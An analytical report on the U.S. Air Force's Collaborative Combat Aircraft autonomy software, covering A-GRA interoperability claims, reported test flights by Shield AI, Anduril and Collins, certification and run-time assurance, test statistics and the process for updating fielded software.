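Hivemind has the widest public record. Shield AI's Ben Bradley wrote in *Beyond the Airframe* (2026) that the company had integrated it on more than 20 platforms. But integration does not always mean the software has flown. On 13 February 2026, Shield AI (2026) described Hivemind as successfully integrated on the YFQ-44A, 11 days before it first flew on that aircraft.

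The three companies with first-round funding and the two Increment 1 aircraft make six possible pairs, and public reports identify flights by three of those pairs. Whichever company becomes the primary provider, the Air Force will depend on a pair with no publicly reported flights. Collins's Sidekick would have to fly the FQ-44A, while software from Shield AI or Anduril would have to fly the FQ-42A.

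### The claim that both products flew both jets

The A-GRA page on Open Arsenal, the Air Force's portal, contradicts the table. It says that Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown on both manufacturers' prototypes, citing *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, an early 2026 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The article reports only that both products "have flown aircraft from both General Atomics and Anduril", without specifying prototypes.

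Hivemind fits the looser wording because General Atomics makes the MQ-20. It does not fit the portal's version because, according to Bradley, there was only time for Hivemind to fly the General Atomics CCA in simulation.

There is less evidence for Sidekick. The article names only one aircraft that Sidekick had flown, the YFQ-42A. Collins has not identified the other aircraft it flew during its classified development, so they could include an Anduril jet.

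Official statements from the time describe only the two fixed pairs the U.S. Air Force had announced in February. Later that month, Colonel Helfrich spoke of "two different mission autonomies flying on two different aircraft" at an Air & Space Forces Association panel (transcript in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). The magazine probably compressed these pairings into one sentence, and the portal's summary then made the claim stronger.

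Fixed pairs of aircraft and software can hide faults in a standard. Suppose A-GRA left one field ambiguous, and Anduril and Shield AI agreed to read it one way while General Atomics and Collins agreed on another. Both pairs would work, and the fault would appear only when Shield AI's Hivemind was put on the General Atomics jet. Shield AI's simulated flights should catch such a fault if they run the jet's real flight software, but not if they use a stand-in written from the same ambiguous document.

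Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* took the February results as showing that multiple companies can supply the hardware and software for CCA. That is a fair reading, but the headline implies more than the tests achieved, because no one had yet swapped software between the aircraft. In June the U.S. Air Force went further, promising that A-GRA compliance ensures any pool vendor's software can be "easily integrated, quickly updated, and ported across different physical aircraft platforms". No public flight of an Increment 1 aircraft has yet tested whether the software can be ported in this way.

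### Four hours under a ground operator's commands

In the first reported flight of separately bought software on a CCA, a person at a ground console activated Sidekick aboard a YFQ-42A and sent it mission commands. The aircraft carried them out accurately for more than four hours, according to General Atomics' account in The Aviationist. The company also reported that Sidekick and the aircraft's mission systems exchanged data reliably.

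The four-hour flight is good evidence that messages crossed the interface, because a wrong unit or a missing reply would probably have caused a visible error in that time. Its length also suggests that the connection stayed stable, which a ten-minute demonstration could not establish.

The flight is weaker evidence about the software's behaviour. Ryan Bunge of Collins said it highlighted Sidekick's ability to support "a broad spectrum of combat-relevant behaviors", but the published account does not list the commands or define an accurate response. Following a series of headings for four hours and choosing a position from which to intercept another aircraft would both count as carrying out an operator's commands, but the first is much easier.

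Bunge also called the integration rapid, but The Aviationist pointed out that Collins gave no timeframe. News of Collins's selection had appeared the previous September, so Collins and General Atomics had at least four months to prepare, although they may not have spent all of that time on the integration.

### Changing software in flight

The YFQ-44A's flight on 24 February went further, because two mission autonomy products directed the same jet on one sortie. Hivemind first worked through a series of test cards, written lists of manoeuvres and conditions. Anduril then switched to Lattice, which repeated the test points before the aircraft landed.

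Shield AI reported that Hivemind completed every test point needed to demonstrate full integration, including handling mission changes in flight and some "initial operational behaviors", which the company did not name. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen, whose squadron works with the software vendors almost daily, described more modest progress. According to AFA's transcript, he told the panel that his unit was treating mission autonomy much like a student pilot, starting with whether the software could stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft.

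At the same panel, Helfrich cited the switch as evidence that A-GRA lets the Air Force make changes "very quickly, even in flight". The flight showed that two products could each command the same jet, and that the flight autonomy kept the aircraft under control during the handover. But only the handover was quick, since the engineers had almost certainly loaded both programs before takeoff, and the work of adapting each to the aircraft was already done.

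Hivemind's half of the flight is a better test of the interface than Lattice's because it joined the work of two competitors. Anduril wrote both Lattice and the YFQ-44A's flight autonomy, so its engineers could settle any ambiguity in the standard among themselves. The company did not say whether Lattice used only A-GRA messages or some private ones as well.

The switch could have been most useful for comparing the two products. When products fly the same test points on the same aircraft on the same day, conditions are nearly identical, so differences in fuel use or in how closely each follows its assigned path would come mostly from the software. Neither company published such measurements.

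Northrop Grumman has made a similar software swap on its Talon IQ test aircraft, a Model 437 jet. According to Open Arsenal's summary, Hivemind flew a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres, and the aircraft then switched back to Prism, Northrop's own software. This flight changed the whole mission autonomy product, while the earlier Talon IQ flight that Liu and Noble listed swapped individual skills from two other companies.

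The Talon IQ flight supports the claim about behaviour a little better than the YFQ-44A's does, because the summary names the tactical tasks that the software performed. The flight used Shield AI's Hivemind. The company's software has now directed jets from General Atomics, Anduril and Northrop Grumman, which is the best public evidence that mission autonomy can move between manufacturers. That evidence does not show how much engineering work each move took, or how much of the earlier work Shield AI could reuse. Northrop could measure this by repeating the exchange on its CCA prototype, the YFQ-48A Talon Blue. *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the prototype had flown by 3 October 2026.

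### Two jets in formation

The first CCA formation flight took place on 26 October 2026 and became public in November. According to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), two FQ-44As running Hivemind flew together over the Nevada Test and Training Range while an operator on the ground gave general directions. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) makes clear that the main claim comes from the vendor.

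The jets practised counter-air tactics beyond visual range, against aircraft too distant to see. AI systems already routinely fly mock dogfights at close range, and longer-range combat is the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At long range, each aircraft depends on radar and its partners' reports, so timing between the aircraft is very important.

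For example, one jet might fire a missile and turn away while its partner keeps tracking the target. If each side flies towards the other at 250 metres per second, the gap closes at 500 metres per second. If the first jet turns away ten seconds before its partner has found the target, the enemy comes five kilometres closer while neither jet is tracking it.

This flight provides the best evidence of any public flight that the software can perform a demanding behaviour. Only eight months earlier, Hivemind was working through its first test points on a single YFQ-44A. But coordinated manoeuvres do not establish that the tactics would defeat an opponent. That would take repeated trials against aircraft that react, with a record of how often the pair won.

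The flight shows much less about the interface. Both jets were of the same type and ran the same product, so they could have coordinated using Shield AI's own conventions. A jet running Hivemind might not be able to share a target that way with one running Sidekick. This matters little while one primary provider supplies the software for every Increment 1 aircraft, but would matter more if the Air Force licensed a second product for part of the fleet or if Increment 2 aircraft came with different software.

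The flight also did not involve moving Hivemind to a new type of aircraft, because the software had been flying on that type since February. The eight months since then do not show how long such a move takes, because Shield AI spent at least some of them developing new tactics. If those tactics carry over to the FQ-42A with little change, the company will need less time on that aircraft.

### Emerald Flag

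Both types of CCA have now gone to the same exercise, Emerald Flag. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The report came out on 3 December, just after the aircraft arrived, so there are no findings from the exercise yet. The journey mainly provides evidence about the aircraft and their flight autonomy.

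Emerald Flag is a test exercise that the Air Force's 96th Test Wing has led since 2020, usually focusing on networks and command and control. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that the exercise would include the first live demonstration of an "end-to-end chain" with CCA, presumably from finding a target to attacking it. It would also be the first time that CCA joined older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive mission against enemy aircraft. Earlier CCA missile shots had used digital targets, as in the test described in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

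Bartlett expected the CCA part to be small. Some of the questions he wanted answered were basic questions about messages, such as whether the radio works and whether the button for designating a target does what it should. A mission among many crewed aircraft could also provide evidence about behaviour, since the CCAs would have to keep clear of aircraft whose pilots are not directing them.

If the aircraft carry the software they flew with in February, Emerald Flag could also test whether Sidekick and Hivemind respond consistently to the same orders, which the formation flight could not. Both products would fly in the same mission, perhaps under the same controllers. If one responded to an order with a sensible patrol and the other rejected it, the difference would expose a gap in the standard. The exercise would still reveal little about porting unless the Air Force put one of the products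 on the other company's jet.

### Hours, weeks and months

Open Arsenal advertises that porting takes hours, Bradley estimates weeks, and Anduril spent "several months" working with Shield AI before Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A.

Another project also took months, by Shield AI's own account. In December 2025, Hivemind flew two of the Navy's BQM-177A target drones at once, four months after its first flight on that type. Shield AI (2026) called the December flight the capstone of a "multi-month integration and test campaign".

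The estimates are compatible if they cover different periods of the work. The first time a vendor puts its software on an aircraft, its engineers have to connect the messages and adapt the software to how that aircraft turns and accelerates. They then run it with the aircraft's software in simulation, and again with the real computers and equipment on the ground, as Anduril and Shield AI did before February's flight. Bradley's estimate of weeks may cover only the initial connection, or it may apply to a vendor that has had plenty of practice.

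Once that work is complete, installing the product again mostly means loading files that engineers have already tested and checking that they run. A few hours is plausible for that. The average time per swap, for one product on one type of aircraft, is

T = I / k + s + r

where I is the time spent on the first integration, k is the number of swaps, s is the time needed to load and check the software, and r is any new testing that each swap requires because one of the products has changed.

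Suppose, for illustration, that the first integration takes a team 1,200 working hours, loading the software takes six hours for each swap, and nothing needs retesting. A single swap then takes 1,206 hours, but the average over 100 swaps is 18 hours. If each swap also needs 40 hours of new testing, the average stays above 46 hours, however often the Air Force changes the software.

So the Air Force can switch products within hours only if it has already prepared both for the aircraft in question. The six companies in its pool and the two Increment 1 jets make 12 possible pairs, of which only three are publicly known to have flown. If a war exposed a flaw in the primary provider's tactics, a licence for an unprepared product would be of little immediate use. Preparing a second product for both jets in peacetime would cost money, and the Air Force might never need it.

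Later ports may take less time than the months spent on the YFQ-44A. The aircraft had first flown only about four months before Hivemind flew on it, so the engineers were fitting new software to a jet still in early testing. Bradley says that Shield AI gets faster with every new platform. But Anduril said that similarities in how the two companies develop software made it easier to work together, so vendors with less in common could take longer. Nobody has published how long a comparable integration took without A-GRA, so it is unclear how much the standard helped.

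Putting Hivemind on the FQ-42A would be a clearer test, because the software has flown for months on another CCA, the FQ-42A is in production, and the standard is public. If Shield AI could reproduce October's tactics on that jet within a few weeks, the Air Force would have good evidence that its vendors are interchangeable. If that took most of a year, the Air Force could still replace a vendor, but not fast enough to respond to a surprise in combat.

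## Testing and certifying software that makes tactical decisions

Officials must approve the software before it can be used in war, however quickly a vendor can move it to another jet. They have to accept that the aircraft is safe to fly, that it carries and releases weapons safely, that its remaining cyber risks are tolerable and that crews can use it in combat. Different officials make these decisions, and evidence that satisfies one may be of little use to another.

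### Who approves what

The Air Force normally divides the authority as follows:

| Approval | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Whether a stated configuration is safe to fly | The Technical Airworthiness Authority, a senior Air Force engineer, or that engineer's delegates |
| Weapons safety | Whether a weapon is safe to handle, carry and release | The Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board for the weapon's design; the aircraft's programme office for carriage and release |
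| Cybersecurity | Whether the remaining risk of intrusion is acceptable | An authorising official, who grants an "authority to operate" |
| Operational testing | Whether ordinary crews can use the system in realistic combat | The Air Force's operational test centre runs the tests; a Pentagon director approves the plans for major programmes and reports to Congress |

Operational testing produces a report rather than a certificate, but federal law bars major programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they have finished their initial operational tests.

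The Pentagon published a new edition of its airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026, after three years of work with industry. The new edition separates the checks an aircraft needs before flight testing from those it needs before operations, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace. A CCA prototype can therefore fly for months without meeting the full standard for service.

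### Standards written for predictable software

Engineers have long experience of approving flight control software. SAE International's *Aerospace* (2012) gives 113 pages of recommended practice for specifying and testing flight control on military uncrewed aircraft. Engineers usually start with written requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and then run tests that exercise every branch of the program. At the strictest level of DO-178C, a civil standard that military programmes often borrow, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

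This method doesn't work well for a neural network. A network trained to fly patrols performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the radar detects, so a handful of tests can exercise all of its code and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour. That behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and engineers can't trace any one of them to a requirement such as "do not cross in front of the fighter".

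A developer can reduce the problem by freezing the network after training, so that the same input always produces the same output, and by stating the conditions in which crews may use it. The developer can also add an independent safeguard. MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, requires the most rigorous work on software that controls a hazard when no person or other system can intervene, and less when such a safeguard exists. A developer who cannot explain a learned tactic therefore has a strong reason to put simple, well-understood software between the tactic and anything dangerous, as A-GRA does with flight autonomy.

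### Whether updates leave airworthiness alone

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center promises that mission updates will not affect airworthiness, a stronger claim than Liu and Noble make for A-GRA. The promise is reasonable for some updates. If a vendor changes the order in which the radar searches two sectors, the aircraft flies as before. The airworthiness engineers need only be confident that the updated mission software cannot crash the flight computer or flood it with messages, and they can establish that once for the barrier between the mission software and the flight software.

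Other updates change how the aircraft flies without breaking any limit. Suppose a new tactic uses 3 g turns where the old one used 2.6 g. The flight autonomy accepts both, but fatigue damage to metal rises steeply with load. If it grows with the fifth power, a plausible assumption for an aluminium structure, each turn now does about twice as much damage. The Air Force then has to inspect or retire the airframe sooner. A tactic that fires missiles in a different order may also leave the aircraft flying for longer with an uneven load.

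Someone also has to decide which kind of update has arrived, which is itself an airworthiness judgement. The Air Force could decide quickly by agreeing in advance on limits for fatigue, computer load and weapon sequences, and approving any update that stays within them. It was already trying to speed up the wider process in July 2026, when its specialists held a panel on streamlining airworthiness, according to the U.S. Air Force.

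### The April 2026 crash

The only publicly known loss of a CCA came from the flight software, which is supposed to protect the aircraft from problems elsewhere. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026, and the company and the Air Force traced the crash to a weight and centre-of-gravity error in a joint review.

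The fighter autopilot written for the YFQ-42A was new and had flown about 43 sorties, Trimble (2026) reported in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard.

Alexander described it as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. Software of this type starts with the desired motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work out which control movements should produce it, so errors in the model can lead to the wrong movements. An aircraft responds more sharply to the controls when its centre of gravity is further back. If the model places the centre of gravity too far forward, the autopilot will move the controls too much. General Atomics has not disclosed the size or direction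 of the actual error.

According to Defense One, technical authorities approved the corrected software, and flights resumed on 20 May, a little over six weeks after the crash. Less than a month later, the Air Force gave General Atomics a production contract. Colonel Helfrich said the crash was not a factor in the decision.

The crash is evidence that flight autonomy can fail, and that a flight-critical repair can be approved within weeks when the Air Force is in a hurry. It is not evidence for or against mission autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is separate from the software that Collins and Shield AI supply, and no published account blames a tactical command. The crash also did not test the barrier between the autopilot and the mission software.

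Helfrich argued that the response to the crash vindicated a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. The argument is a good one for an uncrewed aircraft, because a crash over empty desert costs money but doesn't kill a pilot. But the policy reduces operational risk only if faults appear during testing, and rare faults often don't.

### Safe flight and bad decisions

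Isolation protects an aircraft from its own mission software. It offers much less protection to anyone nearby.

Suppose a CCA is flying 600 metres to one side of an F-22, with both at 250 metres per second. The F-22 pilot turns 30 degrees towards the CCA to avoid a missile. Once the fighter is on its new heading, the sideways gap closes at 125 metres per second, and the CCA has less than five seconds to get out of the way. If the mission autonomy keeps the CCA flying straight, the aircraft breaks no speed or load limit and enters no forbidden area, so the flight autonomy would detect no problem unless it also tracked the fighter.

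Misidentification is even harder to catch. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 radar contacts are hostile, and that the software recognises 95 percent of those but also labels 2 percent of the others hostile. It will then label about 48 enemies correctly and 19 other aircraft wrongly, so more than a quarter of its "hostile" labels will be mistakes. The mislabelled aircraft could be airliners or friendly jets. The flight autonomy would still intercept them safely, so tests of flight safety would not reveal the error.

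A human controller may notice such an error before anyone fires, but the error can do harm earlier, for instance by drawing the CCA away from the aircraft it was protecting. The airworthiness authority has no standard for judging that error, because the aircraft flew as it should.

### Run-time assurance

*Run-time assurance* lets engineers use software that they cannot fully verify. A simple, trusted monitor overrides the complex software when it is about to break a safety limit. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system does the same to human pilots. If it calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

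A CCA could enforce a minimum altitude in the same way. The monitor has to know how much height a recovery will use, which at constant speed is

h = vτ sin γ + (v² / g) ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

where v is the speed, τ is the delay before the aircraft responds, γ is the angle of the dive, n is the load in the pull-up and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, with a half-second delay and a 3 g pull-up, the recovery uses about 475 metres. If the floor is at 1,500 metres, the monitor must take over at about 1,975.

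The monitor doesn't have to determine why the mission autonomy is diving, because the recovery is the same whether the cause is a target chase or a fault. Engineers can therefore certify a few lines of arithmetic and one manoeuvre without having to certify the neural network.

The monitor's calculation still depends on correct data. If a heavy load limits the aircraft to a 2 g pull-up, the recovery uses about 865 metres, and a monitor that assumed 3 g would act almost 400 metres too late. An error about weight, like the one behind the April crash, could cause both the autopilot and the monitor to fail unless the monitor had its own source of information.

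The Air Force Test Pilot School has tried something close to this on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. In April 2026 it tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026). Kohler does not report how often the rules took effect or whether they ever did so unnecessarily.

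In combat, a monitor that unnecessarily forces a CCA up to its minimum altitude may lift it into view of an enemy radar. Two monitors can also conflict, for example if the only pull-up that avoids the ground takes the CCA towards the F-22.

A monitor needs a limit that a simple program can measure and a response that is nearly always safe. A minimum distance from the fighter usually meets both conditions. A rule against blocking the pilot's shot is much harder to specify because it depends on what the pilot intends. There is no simple rule for checking identification. A monitor that could reliably detect when the software had mislabelled an airliner would be a better identification program, and the vendor should use it in place of the original.

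### How many flights are enough

Where no rule can catch a bad decision, the Air Force has to judge the software by its record. If each sortie has the same chance p of a failure, independently of the others, the chance of flying n sorties without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need so many clean sorties that a system with exactly that rate would manage them no more than 5 percent of the time:

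n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A single failure along the way raises the total by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Sorties needed with no failures | Sorties needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Four test aircraft, each flying three sorties a week, would need almost five years to fly 3,000 sorties. A fleet of 150, each flying twice a week, would need ten weeks, but by then the software would already be in service. Strictly, any update that changes the software's behaviour also restarts the count.

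The public record falls far short of these numbers. Even if all of the new autopilot's roughly 43 flights had gone well, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 percent.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test sorties resemble combat sorties. Three thousand patrols in clear desert air would reveal little about how the software behaves when an enemy jams the aircraft's radar. The testers must also decide what counts as a failure. They can count crashes easily, but two experienced pilots may disagree about whether a patrol was badly placed.

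The Air Force qualifies fighter pilots on their instructors' judgement, after far fewer than 3,000 sorties. Software could arguably be judged the same way, and Lieutenant Colonel Jensen's unit does treat it rather like a student. But instructors can draw on a lifetime's experience of how people make mistakes. A pilot who handles ten kinds of interception well will probably handle the eleventh sensibly. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that of a neural network, and every aircraft running the same software would share any flaw in it.

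### What simulation can add

Simulation is the only practical way to close most of the gap. A computer can run thousands of sorties overnight, including ones too dangerous to fly, and repeat a failure until engineers understand it. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted its new air combat programme to improve modelling and simulation as well as AI.

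Running more simulated sorties makes the estimated failure rate more precise, but it does not correct for conditions missing from the simulation. Suppose the software fails once in 10,000 simulated sorties, but one real sortie in 100 meets a kind of jamming that the simulation lacks, and the software fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then about 1 in 200, or about 50 times the predicted rate.

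The Air Force would therefore have to validate several models before relying on the simulation results. The simulated aircraft must turn, slow down and burn fuel like the real one. The simulated radar must miss targets and report false ones as often as the real radar does, and messages must be delayed or lost at realistic rates. The opponent's behaviour is the hardest to validate, because the Air Force cannot check its model against a real Chinese squadron. It must also model the people controlling the aircraft, since a busy pilot gives late and ambiguous orders.

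A good way to check the simulation is to use it to predict the results of a flight before the flight happens, then compare the prediction with the actual results. If engineers then adjust the simulation to match those results, they need a new flight to test the adjusted version. Agreement on routine patrols gives little assurance about combat, so the flights should include the situations where the software is most likely to fail.

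### Trials on crewed F-16s

The most open attempt to connect simulation with flight uses F-16s that carry a human pilot. It began with DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put AI agents in control of the X-62A. DARPA announced in 2024 that the team had flown 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between December 2022 and September 2023. In 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, in what The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) calls the first dogfight between a human and an AI.

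During the dogfights, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to switch the AI off. DARPA did not disclose who won. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the following May, an AI-controlled F-16 flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet.

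These flights were strong evidence that an AI agent could manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without endangering it, but weaker evidence about combat, because the agents did not have to find their opponent. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager at DARPA, told Aerospace America that the agents had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors.

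The Test Pilot School removed part of that advantage in April 2026. In its HAVE HEAT project, Lockheed Martin's AI used live data from an infrared sensor pod to steer the X-62A towards real aircraft. The X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 would be too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10. The school plans to add a radar next.

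A second project, VENOM, converts ordinary F-16s so that researchers no longer depend on one unusual aircraft. The first three reached Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 2024, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA Awards BAE Systems $4 Million for Autonomous Beyond Visual Range Air* (2024). They began flying with the new equipment in June 2026, and in July an AI agent took control, with a test pilot handling the takeoff and landing. The equipment leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can take back control with a switch, according to DARPA (2026).

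VENOM is also a rough comparison for the Air Force's airworthiness claim. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that the team spent months on ground tests, including checks of the aircraft's overall airworthiness, even though the core software was untouched. That was a first installation with new hardware, so a later change of software should need less work. Still, the tests suggest that separation makes the first approval easier to argue for but not quick.

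The VENOM jets will test agents for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR), which aims at combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA has invested more than $132 million in the programme. The agents will start with dogfights, then face single opponents at increasing distances, then fight in pairs and finally in teams of four. Valpiani said a new human pilot takes perhaps one to two years to master that last stage. Throughout, the agents will use the F-16's own sensors and have no more information than a pilot would.

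DARPA intends to pass the resulting agents to the CCA programme, but the two schedules are poorly aligned. AIR began flying single aircraft only in July 2026, when Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI. Three months later, two CCA were already practising beyond-visual-range tactics in formation. The Air Force plans to choose its primary provider by summer 2027, quite possibly before AIR has answered those questions.

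The F-16 trials also have a pilot in the cockpit as a safeguard, which a CCA lacks. The pilot can sense that a manoeuvre is wrong before it breaks any limit and take over at once. A controller in another aircraft sees less and has to act through a radio link.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Vendors and programme officials both have an interest in good test results, so Congress created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The director's office checks whether the services' test plans are realistic, but does not fly the aircraft itself. It reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the weapons work.

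In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to end its contractor support and cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He wrote in a memorandum that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

There is a reasonable case for some reduction, because the services have their own test organisations and a second layer of review can delay a programme that depends on frequent updates. But Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

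Hegseth's order could not change the office's legal duties, which far fewer people now have to carry out. Software like the CCA's makes the work harder because a reviewer has to examine the simulation and the choice of scenarios as well as the flights. Contractors had also supplied much of the office's technical expertise. If the remaining staff cannot do that work, the Air Force officials who are buying mission autonomy will be the main judges of whether it is ready for combat.

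## Updating the software after the aircraft is in service

Whoever judges mission autonomy ready for combat will have to judge it again each time the vendor changes it. The Air Force expects frequent changes. When it published A-GRA, Dennis D'Angelo, executive director of the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, promised to upgrade weapons "at the speed of modern software". A commercial website can change several times a day, but a CCA update has to pass tests and approvals that a website doesn't need, then reach aircraft that may be spread across several bases.

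### From a pilot's complaint to the flight line

Suppose that in an exercise the opposing side tries a new kind of jamming, which makes false contacts appear on a CCA's radar for a second or two at a time. The mission autonomy software turns the aircraft to investigate each one, leaving a gap in the patrol. The F-22 pilot complains at the debriefing. The table lists the stages of the fix, with invented durations in days.

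| Step | Work | Waiting | Likely reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2 | 5 | Classified recordings have to reach the vendor |
| Code change | 5 | 3 | The engineers have other requests to finish |
| Automated build | 1 | 0 | None, unless the build fails |
| Compliance test | 1 | 1 | Engineers disagree about what a failed test means |
| Simulation | 2 | 3 | Someone has to examine each unexpected result |
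| Flight check | 1 | 10 | Test aircraft and airspace are scarce |
| Security approval | 2 | 15 | Reviewers have a queue and ask for missing evidence |
| Loading and crew briefing | 3 | 6 | Some aircraft and crews are away |

The vendor's engineers replay the recordings and find that the software treats every radar contact as worth investigating. They change it to ignore any contact that lasts less than three seconds. An automated build turns the new source code into a program that the aircraft can run, and the A-GRA test harness checks the program's messages. Liu and Noble credit the rebuilt harness with shortening the cycle of changing and testing the software. They are still developing automated compliance tools for UCI and AMS GRA, so checks against those standards probably take more manual work.

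Testers then fly the update on many simulated patrols, followed by a real one against the new jamming. A security official accepts the remaining cyber risk, maintainers load the update, and crews learn what has changed. If the update affects how the aircraft selects or engages targets, it may need a further review under Pentagon weapons policy.

The process takes 60 days in this example, but people work on the update for only 17 of them. If the engineers wrote code twice as fast, the Air Force would get the update 2.5 days, or 4 percent, sooner. Removing the wait for security approval would shorten the process by a quarter. The real proportions for CCA are not public, but MeriTalk reported that many defence agencies consider security authorisation the longest step in developing and deploying software.

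### Regression testing

The fix in the example could cause a new fault. An enemy aircraft that is hard to detect by radar may also appear for only a second or two, and the updated software would ignore it. If the engineers tested only against the new jamming, they would miss the fault.

*Regression testing* means rerunning old tests on changed software to check that it still does what it did before. Much of it is easy to automate. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) recommends automating tests of individual pieces of code, whole functions, security and how the parts work together. It also tells programmes to reuse test results wherever they can, so that approving organisations don't repeat each other's work.

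Tests of tactics are harder to automate because the results vary from one run to the next. If the old version succeeded in 90 percent of simulated patrols and the new one succeeds in 88 percent, the software may have got worse or the difference may be chance. To tell which, engineers need roughly this many runs with each version:

n = (a + b)² × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

where p is the old success rate and q is the lower rate that they want to be able to detect. The values of a and b depend on how many errors they will tolerate. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real decline, a is 1.645 and b is 0.842. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent then takes about 155 runs with each version, and detecting a fall from 90 to 88 percent takes about 3,000. Only a simulator can supply that many.

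Somebody also has to investigate each false alarm. If the engineers test 200 situations this way, about ten will appear to have got worse even when nothing has changed. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would nearly eliminate false alarms, but would raise the number of runs needed per situation from 3,000 to about 7,600.

Engineers can sometimes test only the parts of the program that a change could affect. They can do this for the three-second rule, which is one line of ordinary code. But retraining a neural network to handle one kind of jamming changes numbers that the network also uses for everything else, so the engineers have to rerun all the tests.

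Automated testing runs only the tests that people have thought to write. In the example, the engineers would catch the fault only if their tests already included a case where an aircraft appears briefly on radar. They also need pilots to judge some of the results.

### The rules now in force

The *software acquisition pathway* is a set of Pentagon rules for buying software. Programmes on the pathway release a basic version early and keep improving it using feedback from users, whereas traditional weapons programmes fix their requirements years in advance. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) lists continuous contact between users, developers and buyers among the pathway's requirements. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth made the pathway the preferred choice for software in both weapons and business systems, according to AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*.

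The instruction that governs the pathway dates from October 2020, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no later edition. The instruction requires programmes to deliver new capability to users at least once a year. Programmes may deliver more often, but a vendor could meet the minimum and still leave a pilot waiting for months. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, also warn that the Pentagon's buying rules may not keep pace with the changing data and models on which AI depends.

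The Pentagon's main remedy for slow security approval is *continuous authority to operate*. An ordinary authority to operate usually expires after a set period, and a major change to the software can require a new review. Under the continuous version, an official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can release updates without a full reauthorisation each time. A Department of Defense (2022) memorandum sets no expiry date for this approval, as long as the team tracks its risks in real time. The team must also actively defend its systems against attack and use an approved design for its software pipeline.

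A server is easier to monitor in real time than a CCA, which may keep its radios silent in combat, so the Air Force would probably have to rely on checks before takeoff and logs after landing. A continuous authority covers only cyber risk. In the example, it could remove most of the 15-day wait for security approval, but the update would still need its flight check and crew briefing.

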